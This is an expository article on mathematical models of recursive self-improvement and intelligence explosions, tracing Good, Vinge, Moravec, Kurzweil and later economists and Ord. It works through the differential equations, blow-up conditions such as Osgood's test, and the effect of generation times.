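# Mathematical models of intelligence growth and the role of accumulated world knowledge

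## The feedback loop and the quantities in it

Mathematical models of intelligence growth are equations for how fast machine capability rises once machines help to design better machines. Computer scientists and futurists wrote the best-known early ones between 1985 and 2003, and economists and AI forecasters have taken the subject up again since about 2017. Most of the models contain the same feedback loop, in which new knowledge is used to build better machines and better machines produce new knowledge faster. Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems do some or all of the work of building better AI systems. If this leads to a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine capability, researchers call it an intelligence explosion. The knowledge in the loop is often called "world knowledge", meaning the accumulated facts, designs and methods that a civilisation or an AI system can draw on,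 though some models count only knowledge of how to build computers.

### The argument in words

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the loop about twenty years before anyone wrote it as an equation. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard and working up, at growing expense, to the level of a baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a better one. Good expected an "explosive" development of science from that point, by which he meant far faster than any science had developed before. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

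Later writers usually quote the version of the argument in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines. Good concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

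The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explained in *The Singularity* why the process should repeat, which Good had not spelled out. Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than any person. It is then better than people at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, the one it designs can be more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor. If every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines.

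Machine intelligence can rise with every generation without exploding. If one machine gains 10 points over its predecessor on some scale, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on, every machine beats the one before, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. Good's argument also doesn't specify how long each design job takes. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, notes that Chalmers discusses diminishing returns as one of several structural obstacles, along with limits to intelligence itself. Whether an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, as Good claimed, depends on the gain per round and the time per round, neither of which he estimated.

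In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge focused on time. He argued that when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will be much faster and will probably include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He compared this to evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection allows, with the world acting as its own simulator. People can run "what if's" in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations much faster would accelerate problem-solving again. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

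He also described how the loop might fail. Hardware would improve for a while and then level off, because nobody had automated the design work needed for further improvement. The world would then have some very powerful computers but no runaway growth.

### Two links

Vinge's failure story works because the loop has two parts, and one can break while the other holds. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, gave each part its own equation. In general form they are:

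V = f(W)

dW/dt = g(V, W, other inputs)

W is world knowledge, and V is computing power. In Moravec's opening equations, V means the memory and speed of a computer. In a later equation, it means the computing power of the whole world. The function f describes how knowledge raises computing power. Moravec had in mind knowledge such as a sorting algorithm that gets the same result with half the computation, or a circuit technique that fits twice as many gates into a given space. The function g describes how fast new knowledge arrives. This depends on computers and may also depend on other inputs, such as human researchers, money or experimental results.

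Knowledge here is a stock, an amount that exists at a given moment, like the water in a bath. The symbol dW/dt stands for a flow, the amount added per unit of time, like the water coming from the tap. An equation that relates a flow to the current size of the stocks is a differential equation. One can approximate its solution by hand, in yearly steps. If a stock starts at 100 and the yearly flow is a tenth of the stock, the first year adds 10 and makes 110, the second adds 11 and makes 121, and after ten years the stock is 259. In the differential equation, the flow changes continuously with the stock instead of once a year, so the stock after ten years is 272.

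Substituting f into g gives a single equation in which knowledge drives its own growth, so the outcome depends on the combined strength of the two links. Moravec's first case leaves out the link from computers to knowledge, so knowledge improves computers but doesn't speed up its own growth. He supposed that in "the old days" a roughly constant number of people worked unassisted and added to W at a steady rate.

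### Linear, exponential and faster

Most of the growth in this literature belongs to one of a few families, which are easy to confuse early on. All four columns below fit a stock that stands at 100 and is currently growing by 10 a year.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 150 | 165 | 191 | 200 |
| 9 | 190 | 246 | 430 | 1,000 |
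| 9.9 | 199 | 269 | 543 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 300 | 739 | about 59,500 | no value |

In linear growth the flow stays at 10 however large the stock becomes. In exponential growth the flow is a fixed share of the stock, here 10%. Growth is super-exponential when that share rises without limit, so that the curve eventually overtakes every exponential. The last two columns both show super-exponential growth. The double exponential reaches about 19 billion by year 30 and has a finite value at every date. The hyperbola, whose flow is proportional to the square of the stock, exceeds every finite number before year 10 and has no value afterwards. At year 5 the two differ by only nine units, so a forecaster with noisy data could hardly tell them apart.

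The common formula dX/dt = kX^p, where k is a constant and p is the growth exponent, covers three of the four columns. Linear growth has p = 0, exponential growth has p = 1, and any p above 1 gives a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time. No value of p gives double exponential growth, and the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) objects in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that modellers who start from this formula have ruled out such growth without noticing.

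Ord also warns that "exponential progress" in ability means little unless one knows the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating for players. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds of beating an opponent, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially.

### Two meanings of "singularity", and nine

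The hyperbola's fixed date is a singularity in the mathematical sense, also called a finite-time singularity or blow-up. A technological singularity is a hypothesised break in history caused by greater-than-human intelligence, and it need not involve any infinite quantity. The word's history encouraged confusion between the two meanings. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology and its approach to "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge, who had used the term in a 1983 article, thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself saw superhuman intellect as the essence of the singularity. Chalmers takes Good's recursive mechanism as the core sense, with or without divergence to infinity, while Hutter reserves "singularity" for infinite change in finite time.

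Sandberg (2010), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, complained that the word "singularity" had led people to assume a mathematical singularity and then dismiss the subject as unphysical. He replied that theories of gravity also contain singularities, which physicists take to mark where a theory stops applying. Solomonoff had written much the same of his own equations in 1985, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. It seems right not to reject a model because it reaches infinity, but reaching infinity is not evidence for the model either.

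Sandberg counted nine meanings of "technological singularity" in use. Four of them plainly concern growth:

- accelerating change, in which technology grows exponentially or faster
- self-improving technology, in which better technology speeds up the development of more
- the intelligence explosion
- the complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection brings rising payoffs and rising instability until a crisis changes the dynamics

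He added, with the qualification "to some extent", the inflexion point, where growth along an S-shaped curve begins to slow. Three other meanings are the emergence of superintelligence, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and a shift to a new form of organisation. The last of the nine, infinite progress, is the blow-up taken literally, and Sandberg remarked that few people, if any, find it plausible.

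Superintelligence can emerge without accelerating growth. In one of Sandberg's simplest models, human intelligence stays fixed while machine intelligence rises at a constant rate and eventually surpasses it.

### Facts, skill, speed and numbers

"Intelligence" and "knowledge" each cover several things that can grow separately, and a model's result may depend on which ones its variables represent. It helps to distinguish between stored facts and designs, the skill of using them, the speed of thought, and the number of thinkers.

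Psychologists have long distinguished crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills acquired by learning, from fluid intelligence, the ability to reason in unfamiliar situations. The psychologist Raymond Cattell's investment hypothesis connects them: fluid ability contributes to the learning through which crystallized knowledge develops. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) write this as a pair of coupled differential equations, so their model closely resembles Moravec's scheme but describes a mind instead of a civilisation. In people, fluid reasoning generally peaks and declines earlier than crystallized intelligence.

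Knowledge and reasoning ability can also vary separately in machines. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts human ability tests to AI systems, with ten points for each of ten abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, earned 8 points for general knowledge and none for on-the-spot reasoning. GPT-5, from 2025, earned 9 and 7. Both models are now old, but their scores show a large gain in reasoning with little change in knowledge. Good wrote in 1962 that if machine intelligence had a ceiling, people might have to make do with machines that combined modest intelligence with "an immense store" of knowledge. These would be useful for information retrieval, translation and largely uninspired poetry. He thought such machines would transform research, but in that case he looked to specially bred human geniuses for the intelligence explosion.

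Thinking speed is another separate quantity. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind running very fast "weakly superhuman". He doubted that speed alone would achieve much more, because a thousand years of a dog's thinking might not produce any human insight. Chalmers likewise treats a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion as logically independent. Hutter asked whether the inhabitants of a simulated society would notice an explosion if they were all sped up equally.

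The number of thinkers matters because software is easy to copy. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, observed that the first very intelligent machine is expensive to train but later ones cost very little, because the first machine's memory can be copied into them. He estimated that ten thousand copies would match the computer scientists of his day, but added that one large machine might need far less capacity, because its parts would share ideas in full detail, while human colleagues have only speech. He preferred two experts "in the same head" to two in the same room. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. Collective superintelligence does best on tasks that divide into parts, so a hundred copies of a researcher would help little with a proof in which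 each step depends on the one before.

More computing power can make AI systems faster or more numerous, so V in Moravec's scheme covers both speed and number, while W covers stored designs. Skill has no symbol, and some recent models hold it fixed by design. Ord describes one from 2026, by Tom Davidson and colleagues, in which AI systems do research as well as a person and only their computational efficiency improves. The same hardware then does the work of more and more researchers, but their intelligence stays the same. Ord calls this a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, because real systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

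### From Good to 2026

Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory of machine learning, wrote the earliest equations of this kind in 1985. They linked the size of a partly artificial research community to the computing power that a dollar buys. Vinge's 1993 essay contained no equations, but Moravec supplied some in February 1999 and the inventor Ray Kurzweil published his own in 2001. Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil argued over the results in a 2003 exchange. Kurzweil's equations, in which world knowledge grows double-exponentially, also appear in the appendix to his 2005 popular book, *The Singularity Is Near*.

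Economists had meanwhile built growth models with a similar loop for other purposes. Michael Kremer's 1993 model linked population to technology over very long periods, and Charles Jones's 1995 model allowed for ideas becoming harder to find. Sandberg's 2010 survey reviewed the two traditions together. At about the same time, Chalmers and Hutter examined the underlying argument philosophically, and in 2013 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recast it as a question about the growth rates of "cognitive reinvestment".

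Recent work draws mainly on the economists. Ord traces it from Philippe Aghion and colleagues in 2017 to several papers from 2024 to 2026 that start from Jones's equation and let AI systems supply the research labour. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies the idea beyond AI, arguing that AI able to substitute for human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade. Ord's own paper, from August 2026, returns to Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil because they tried a wider range of functions for the two links than the economists' formula allows. He calls their work little known. The loop was hypothetical when the three of them wrote, but by 2026 Ord could list parts of it that were working. AI systems had found better training algorithms and a faster way to multiply matrices, and were helping to write the code for new AI systems.

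## The equations of Moravec and Kurzweil

Moravec and Kurzweil both wrote equations for the feedback loop, but they disagreed about whether it leads to infinite values at a fixed date. Kurzweil's website published their correspondence in 2003 as *Singularity Math Trialogue*. Vinge, the third correspondent, contributed only a short reply to Moravec's earliest formula.

Nearly all the equations have exact solutions, so it is easy to see which assumption causes which outcome. Moravec chose his units so that the constants disappear. One unit of time is how long unaided human progress takes to multiply computing power by e, about 2.718. If computers double in speed every two years, a unit lasts about 2.9 years. All logarithms below are natural.

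### A formula that folds back in time

Moravec's first attempt, from 1997, was

V = exp(Vt)

where V is the speed of a computer. Without the second V, this would be Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power over time. The extra V multiplies the time elapsed by the speed of the machines. Solving for t gives

t = log(V) / V

As V rises from 1 to e, t rises from 0 to about 0.37. As V rises further, t falls. Speeds of 2 and 4 both correspond to the date 0.347, and a speed of 1,000 corresponds to the date 0.007. The equation has no solution for dates after about 0.37.

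The formula wrongly applies the current speed to all the time since the start, as if today's machines had been running from the beginning. A machine's speed should affect only what happens while it is running. If the relative growth rate of V at each moment is proportional to V, the equation is dV/dt = V². Starting from V = 1, its solution is V = 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1. Moravec withdrew the 1997 formula, and one case of his next model is equivalent to this corrected version.

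### When each idea multiplies

In February 1999 Moravec separated knowledge from speed and linked them by

V = exp(W)

Each step added to W multiplies V by the same factor, because the effects of independent innovations multiply. Two advances that each double computing power together quadruple it, and ten such advances increase it 1,024 times.

Moravec then considered three ways knowledge might grow. With people working unaided, dW/dt = 1. Then W = t and V = exp(t), which is Moore's law.

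If computers produce all new knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, then dW/dt = V = exp(W). Dividing both sides by exp(W) and integrating gives

V = −1/t and W = log(−1/t)

with t negative and counting up to zero. Speed is 1 at one unit before zero, 2 at half a unit before and 4 at a quarter. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before it, so infinitely many doublings fit into a single unit of time. Knowledge grows much less dramatically. By the time V has risen a millionfold, W has gone up by only 14. Moravec noted that the curves might be mistaken for exponentials around t = −1.

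He thought it most realistic to include both people and computers, so that dW/dt = 1 + V. The solution is

V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1)

Long before t = 0 this is almost the same as exp(t), and just before t = 0 it is almost the same as −1/t. Computers contribute as much as people when V = 1, which happens 0.69 units before the blow-up, exactly one doubling time of the old Moore's law. If that doubling time is two years, computers would go from parity with people to infinite speed in two years. There would also be little warning, since three units before the blow-up, or nearly nine years, computers would be only about 5% faster than Moore's law alone would have made them.

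Moravec called V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic" because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching a larger stock of knowledge may take more computation. He therefore tried weaker links, such as V = exp(√W) and V = exp(W^(1/4)), and found that they only delayed the blow-up. If computers do all the work and W starts at zero, the blow-up comes after 1 unit of time for exp(W), 2 units for exp(√W) and 24 units for exp(W^(1/4)). Growth became merely exponential only when he weakened the link to V = W. To his surprise, even V = W² produced a blow-up.

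### When each idea only adds

Kurzweil objected that doubling the world's knowledge should only double computing power. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, published a model built on this assumption, and he restated it in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. His V is calculations per second per unit of cost, and his W includes only knowledge about designing and building computers. The model is

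V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. Substituting one equation into the other gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially, at the rate c₁c₂.

Kurzweil described the linear link as conservative. Like Moravec, he accepted that independent innovations multiply, and he gave much the same examples, including circuit advances and the fast Fourier transform, an algorithm for analysing signals. Their equations differ partly because the two men counted knowledge differently.

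In Moravec's humans-only case, suppose we measure knowledge by its effect on computers, as U = exp(W), instead of by the number of innovations. Then V = U, and since W grows by one unit per unit of time, dU/dt = U = V. These are Kurzweil's equations with the constants set to 1. Moore's law therefore follows if people add ideas at a steady pace without help from computers and each idea multiplies computing power, but it also follows if computers speed up the growth of knowledge and each piece of knowledge adds a fixed amount of computing power. Because both explanations predict the same steady exponential trend, we can't tell from the trend alone whether there is a feedback loop.

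Kurzweil believed that the trend was not steady, because the doubling time of computing power per dollar had shrunk from about three years to about one over the twentieth century. To explain this, he added the resources that society spends on computation, N, and assumed that they grow exponentially too:

N = c₃ exp(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV

The growth rate of W is now c₁c₂N, which itself rises exponentially. The solution is a double exponential:

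W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(exp(c₄t) − 1)]

where W₀ is knowledge at t = 0. Suppose that knowledge doubles every two years at first and that N grows at a continuous rate of 10% a year. After seven years the doubling time is down to about one year, and after fourteen to about six months. Over twenty years, knowledge grows about 4 billion times. With N constant, it would have grown 1,024 times.

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil called the solution a double exponential, but the formula he wrote is not one. It is a constant raised to the power *at*, with the result raised to the power *bt*. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the formula has the form exp(Ct²). Its growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year, whereas the growth rate of a double exponential rises by a fixed percentage. If the growth rate in the example rose each year by a tenth of its starting value, knowledge would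 grow about a millionfold in twenty years instead of 4 billion times. Sandberg repeats the exp(Ct²) form in his survey. The 2005 appendix has a true double exponential.

### Resources that depend on knowledge

Kurzweil's N depends only on the date. Moravec replied that it should depend on W, since better technology leads people to build more computers. He accepted the linear link for each machine and supposed that the number of machines also grows in proportion to knowledge. If V now stands for the computing power of the whole world, then

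V = W²

dW/dt = 1 + V

The solution is W = tan(t), which starts from zero knowledge at t = 0 and goes to infinity at t = π/2, or about 1.57. Computers match the human contribution when W = 1, at t = π/4, halfway to the singularity. The tangent function has infinitely many later singularities, but they have no meaning for the model because W has already reached infinity.

Kurzweil's own prose supports Moravec on this. The 2001 essay describes a "positive feedback loop" in which computation becomes more cost-effective, so society devotes more resources to it. The 2005 appendix attributes the economy's exponential growth to the growing power of technology. In both texts technology increases resources, but the equations omit this effect.

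Sandberg made the same criticism in 2010. He asked why N should not grow in proportion to W, and added that any positive feedback from W to N would produce a finite-time singularity. He is right if N grows as any power of W, however small, but there are weaker kinds of feedback. Suppose that N = 1 + log(W), and set the other constants to 1. Then

dW/dt = W(1 + log W)

W = exp(exp(t) − 1)

which never blows up. It is also exactly the curve that Kurzweil's model produces when N grows as exp(t) from outside. His double exponential is therefore compatible with resources that respond to knowledge, provided that they respond very weakly. When knowledge grows a thousandfold, N = 1 + log(W) rises from 1 to about 8, while under Moravec's assumption the number of computers rises a thousandfold. Much of the dispute comes down to which of these is closer to the truth, and neither man offered evidence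 on how strongly investment responds.

Hal Finney, a programmer outside the correspondence, also criticized Moravec's web page. In his mailing-list post *Re: Hans Moravec* (1999), he objected to the other link, from computers to knowledge. He thought knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because returns would diminish and coordinating ever more computers and people would cause "friction" losses.

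The economist Robin Hanson (1999), in a reply with the same title, saw a more serious problem. He argued that anyone can write down equations with and without singularities, and that exercises like Moravec's in effect tried to reinvent fifty years of research on economic growth. He thought the best guide was whichever equations had best explained growth so far. Hanson also showed that diminishing returns need not prevent faster-than-exponential growth. Economists usually give each factor of production an exponent below 1, so increasing one factor alone adds less and less output. But if the exponents add up to more than 1, increasing all the factors by the same proportion raises output by a larger proportion.

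By Hanson's rule, Finney's losses would prevent the blow-up in Moravec's model only if they reduced the total exponent to 1 or less. Better designs and more machines each enter V = W × W with an exponent of 1, for a total of 2. Without the human contribution, and starting from W = 1, the blow-up comes at t = 1. If losses reduce each exponent to 0.6, the total is 1.2 and the blow-up comes at t = 5.

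### The gap between exponential growth and blow-up

By 2003 the correspondents were discussing a simpler question. They replaced V and W with a single quantity, k, and asked how fast dk/dt must rise with k before growth reaches infinity. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, collected the answers, which he found with the algebra program Maple. He wrote a growth exponent slightly above 1 as (n + 1)/n and started from k = 1:

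dk/dt = k^((n+1)/n)

k = (n/(n − t))^n

The solution blows up at t = n. For an exponent of 2, n = 1, so the blow-up comes at t = 1. With an exponent of 1.1 it comes at t = 10, and with 1.01 at t = 100. If k initially doubles every two years, those times are about 3, 29 and 290 years away. The singularity moves later as n rises and disappears only in the limit, where the exponent is exactly 1 and the solution becomes exp(t).

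The difference is hard to see early on. After one unit of time, a quantity with an exponent of 1.01 has grown by a factor of 2.732, compared with 2.718 for an exponential.

Moravec then looked for something faster than k but slower than every power of k above 1. The logarithm provides it:

dk/dt = k(1 + log k)

k = exp(exp(t) − 1)

This is the double exponential again, now with no outside input. But squaring the logarithm brings the blow-up back:

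dk/dt = k(1 + (log k)²)

k = exp(tan(t))

which reaches infinity at π/2. Squaring the whole factor, to give k(1 + log k)², leads to k = exp(t/(1 − t)) and a blow-up at t = 1.

The pattern in these results becomes clear if one writes y for log k. Dividing dk/dt by k gives dy/dt, so the three equations become dy/dt = 1 + y, dy/dt = 1 + y² and dy/dt = (1 + y)². These are the same kinds of equation as before, with log k in place of k. The earlier rule therefore applies again, and k blows up if the exponent on the factor 1 + log k is above 1 but not if it equals 1.

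One can repeat the step indefinitely. Moravec wrote lp(k) for 1 + log(k) and found that

dk/dt = k × lp(k) × lp(lp(k))

gives a triple exponential, exp(exp(exp(t) − 1) − 1), and that a further factor gives a quadruple one. None of these blows up, but raising the last factor to any power above 1 brings the singularity back. He wondered what the limit would be if one kept adding factors for ever. He imagined a function barely faster than linear, yet only "infinitesimally away from triggering a singularity".

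Moravec's sequence of ever faster safe functions has no final member on the edge of blow-up, because the product of the factors grows without limit for every k above 1. For k = 2, the first six factors are 2, 1.69, 1.53, 1.42, 1.35 and 1.30, and their product is already about 13. Later factors approach 1, but too slowly for the product to converge. If a factor exceeds 1 by a small amount ε, the next exceeds 1 by about ε − ε²/2, so the nth factor is roughly 1 + 2/n and the product grows like n². At k = 1, every factor is 1 and so is the product.

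### Networks and a finite world

Kurzweil wanted to show that real growth follows k log k rather than a higher power of k. In the correspondence, which Sandberg quotes, he argued that doubling the number of people on the internet does not double its value to each of them. He thought that the value to each user grows as the logarithm of the number of users, n, so the total value grows as n log n. He applied the same reasoning to databases and, by extension, to knowledge.

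In the 2005 appendix, Kurzweil contrasted this rule with one from Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, under which a network's value is proportional to n². Kurzweil considered Metcalfe's rule overstated. The choice of rule matters because k reaches infinity in a finite time if its growth rate is proportional to k², but not if the rate is proportional to k log k.

The network argument makes a mild feedback plausible, but it doesn't support the precise conclusion that Kurzweil needed. If the value to each user grew as the square of the logarithm, or as the hundredth root of n, the same equations would reach infinity in a finite time. People can't distinguish these growth rates from a plain logarithm through everyday experience of the internet. Kurzweil also doesn't explain why the value that people get from a network should follow the same formula as the rate at which they add to knowledge.

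Ord arrived at the same function before learning that Kurzweil had proposed it. In his version, k is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of k, because they benefit weakly from one another's work. Ord finds this plausible but warns that the range of functions between exponential growth and blow-up is narrow. Duplicated work, or ideas that get harder to find, could easily push growth out of that range.

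The appendix turns the network argument into an equation and makes a small mistake in solving it. Equation 14 is dW/dt = W + W ln W, and equation 15 gives the solution as W = exp(e^t). Differentiating that expression gives e^t × exp(e^t), which equals W ln W, so the extra W is missing. Starting from W = 1 at t = 0, the correct solution is

W = exp(e^t − 1)

as in Moravec's version. The printed curve is larger by a constant factor of e, so Kurzweil's conclusion that growth is doubly exponential still holds.

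His other argument was that the world is finite. In words that Ord quotes, he found it hard to explain how one could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". This is a good reason to expect any blow-up to stop early, but it doesn't show that the double exponential is the better description until then, since that curve also outgrows every finite limit. Sandberg gives about 10^43 bits as the most information that an object of one kilogram and one metre can physically hold. Starting from 1, the curve exp(exp(t) − 1) passes 10^43 at t = 4.6, which is about 13 years if the quantity initially doubles every two years.

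Kurzweil also accepted limits on his model. In the 2001 essay, he expected that the capacity of matter and energy to support intelligence would become an issue within a couple of centuries, but not in the twenty-first. His idea of the Singularity did not require infinity either. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) compared it to the event horizon around a black hole. Densities there are finite, but an outside observer has difficulty seeing past it.

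### What past growth could settle

Kurzweil thought the historical record matched a double exponential, but in the correspondence both he and Moravec admitted that past data could not distinguish this from growth that becomes infinite in finite time. The difficulty can be seen by comparing exp(exp(t) − 1), which is always finite, with exp(tan(t)), which becomes infinite at t = 1.57. Both start at 1 with the same growth rate, and the first is larger until about t = 1.12, when both have grown nearly eightfold. Someone who saw only that period and expected the leading curve to become infinite would be wrong. By t = 1.5, the first has reached 33 and the second has passed a million.

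Because of the same difficulty, ordinary growth can seem to support almost any model of this kind. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) counts Moravec's 1999 equations among models with a blow-up and notes that their early growth resembles an exponential. It describes current exponential trends as "fully consistent" with its own blow-up model. Those trends are equally consistent with models that have no blow-up.

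Moravec expected curves based on human-paced progress to become obsolete once machines set the pace, whereas Kurzweil expected the established pattern to continue. Kurzweil argued in 2001 that computers were already helping to design their successors, and that whenever one technology reached its limits, another took over.

Moravec's mixed models include a separate human contribution, but Kurzweil's model does not. In Moravec's models this contribution, the 1 in 1 + V, accounts for nearly all progress until shortly before the blow-up, so data from that period show how fast people work but very little about what machines will do. In Kurzweil's model all knowledge comes from computing power and the resources behind it, so nothing in the model changes when machines take over from people. Moravec's structure seems to fit the period in which Kurzweil found his trend better, since people still did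 most of the design work. If it does, the trend is weak evidence for either forecast.

The table lists the main equations without their constants. Unless otherwise noted, W and k equal 1 at t = 0.

| Assumption | Solution | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|
| V = exp(Vt) | t = log(V)/V | None; folds back at t = 0.37 |
| V = exp(W), dW/dt = 1, W = 0 at t = 0 | V = exp(t) | Never |
| V = exp(W), dW/dt = V | V = −1/t | t = 0, one unit after V = 1 |
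| V = exp(W), dW/dt = 1 + V | V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1) | t = 0, 0.69 units after V = 1 |
| V = W, dW/dt = V | W = exp(t) | Never |
| V = W, dW/dt = NV, N = exp(t) | W = exp(exp(t) − 1) | Never |
| V = W², dW/dt = 1 + V, W = 0 at t = 0 | W = tan(t) | t = 1.57, 0.79 units after V = 1 |
| dk/dt = k^((n+1)/n) | k = (n/(n − t))^n | t = n |
| dk/dt = k(1 + log k) | k = exp(exp(t) − 1) | Never |
| dk/dt = k(1 + (log k)²) | k = exp(tan(t)) | t = 1.57 |
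| dk/dt = k(1 + log k)² | k = exp(t/(1 − t)) | t = 1 |

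## When growth reaches infinity and when it is merely fast

Many growth equations have no neat solution like those of Moravec and Kurzweil, but one calculation still settles whether they blow up. Suppose that the growth of a quantity X depends only on its present size:

dX/dt = f(X)

Climbing from X to a slightly higher level X + dX takes a time of dX/f(X), which is distance divided by speed. Adding up these times from the starting level X₀ gives the time needed to reach any higher level. Continuing the sum to infinity gives the blow-up date:

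t* = ∫ dX/f(X), from X₀ to ∞

If f is positive at every level from X₀ upwards and the integral is finite, X passes every finite number before t*. If the integral is infinite, X has a finite value at every date. If f falls to zero at some level, X never gets past it. Mathematicians call this Osgood's test, after William Osgood, who published it in 1898. *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations* (Ceballos-Lira, Macías-Díaz and Villa, 2010) applies it to cracks in metal, which lengthen faster as they get longer.

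### A worked example

If X starts at 1 and its growth rate is f(X) = 0.1X^p, it initially grows by 10% a year whatever the value of p. For p above 1, X reaches infinity in 10/(p − 1) years.

| p | Blow-up | X halfway to the blow-up | X one year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 100 years | 1,024 | 10^20 |
| 1.5 | 20 years | 4 | 400 |
| 2 | 10 years | 2 | 10 |

At p = 1 the time needed to reach X is 10 log(X) years, which has no upper limit, so there is no blow-up.

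At p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Moravec's computers-only case. The doubling times can shrink much more slowly and still add up to a finite time. At p = 1.1, the first doubling takes 6.7 years and each later one takes 93% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take 100 years in total.

A modeller can use the test without knowing f exactly. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses bounds on the growth rate instead. If capability always grows at least as fast as aX^p, with a positive and p above 1, it blows up no later than the solution of dX/dt = aX^p. If it never grows faster than a constant times 1 + X, it doesn't blow up. But the lower bound has to hold at every higher level of capability, which measurements over a limited range can't establish.

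### Between exponential growth and blow-up

The 2017 paper *Numerical integration of blow-up problems* gives two rules of thumb that don't require evaluating the integral. A blow-up requires f(X)/X to rise without limit, and it is certain if f grows at least as fast as X raised to some power greater than 1. A narrow range of functions meets the first condition but not the second, including the products of logarithms that Moravec found.

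The function f(X) = 0.1X(1 + log X) gives a double exponential that also starts at 10% a year. X reaches any given level after 10 log(1 + log X) years. This time has no upper limit, so X never becomes infinite, but the time rises extremely slowly with the level. X reaches 10^20 in 38.5 years and 10^100 in 54. With p = 1.1, X doesn't reach 10^20 until year 99, a year before it becomes infinite, so the double exponential is far ahead for nearly the whole century.

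Curves that blow up on the same date can also differ greatly beforehand. Ord points out that a growth rate of X(log X)² produces faster growth than any hyperbola, whereas exp(X) produces growth that lags behind every hyperbola until the last instant. One can adjust both to match the hyperbola with p = 2, which starts at X = 1, initially grows at 0.1 per year and blows up at year 10. At year 9, the hyperbola has reached 10, while the logarithmic version, 0.1X(1 + log X)², has reached about 8,100 and the exponential version, 0.1 exp(X − 1), only 3.3.

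### Growth in rounds

All these equations assume that a gain in capability speeds up research at the moment it appears. Ord objects that real feedback runs in rounds. Engineers use one AI system to help build the next, and the next system can't contribute until it is finished. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, borrowing the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. If Xₙ is capability after n rounds, then

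Xₙ₊₁ = Xₙ + f(Xₙ)

If every round takes the same time, X can't become infinite in a finite time, because only finitely many rounds can finish in that time and each adds a finite amount. This holds however large the gains are, and even if the rounds get shorter, as long as they stay above some minimum length.

In the earlier example, f(X) = 0.1X², X reaches infinity in year 10 if growth is continuous. With rounds of one year, X is 6.1 in year 10, about 16,000 in year 15 and more than 10^103 in year 20. With rounds of one month, each adding a twelfth as much, X passes a million before year 11. A fixed generation time always removes the infinity, but it changes little else if the rounds are short compared with the time the growth takes.

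Ord's main theorem covers rounds whose length changes. Capability has a finite-time singularity exactly when two things are true:

- the generation times add up to a finite total
- the gains add up to an infinite total

Exceeding one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other, as two of Ord's examples illustrate. Suppose the nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies X by 2^X. Starting from 1, X goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then about 10^620, all within 2.1 units of time. Yet X never becomes infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite total. Now suppose the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to X. The rounds take about 100.6 units in total and the gains have no finite total, so X becomes infinite then. With one unit of time left, however, X has risen by only about 461.

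Ord correctly concludes that whether growth reaches infinity in finite time depends mainly on shortening the rounds rather than enlarging the gains. But in his examples, the process that never reaches infinity grows faster at any time that could matter, so the theorem is a poor guide to which process is more dangerous.

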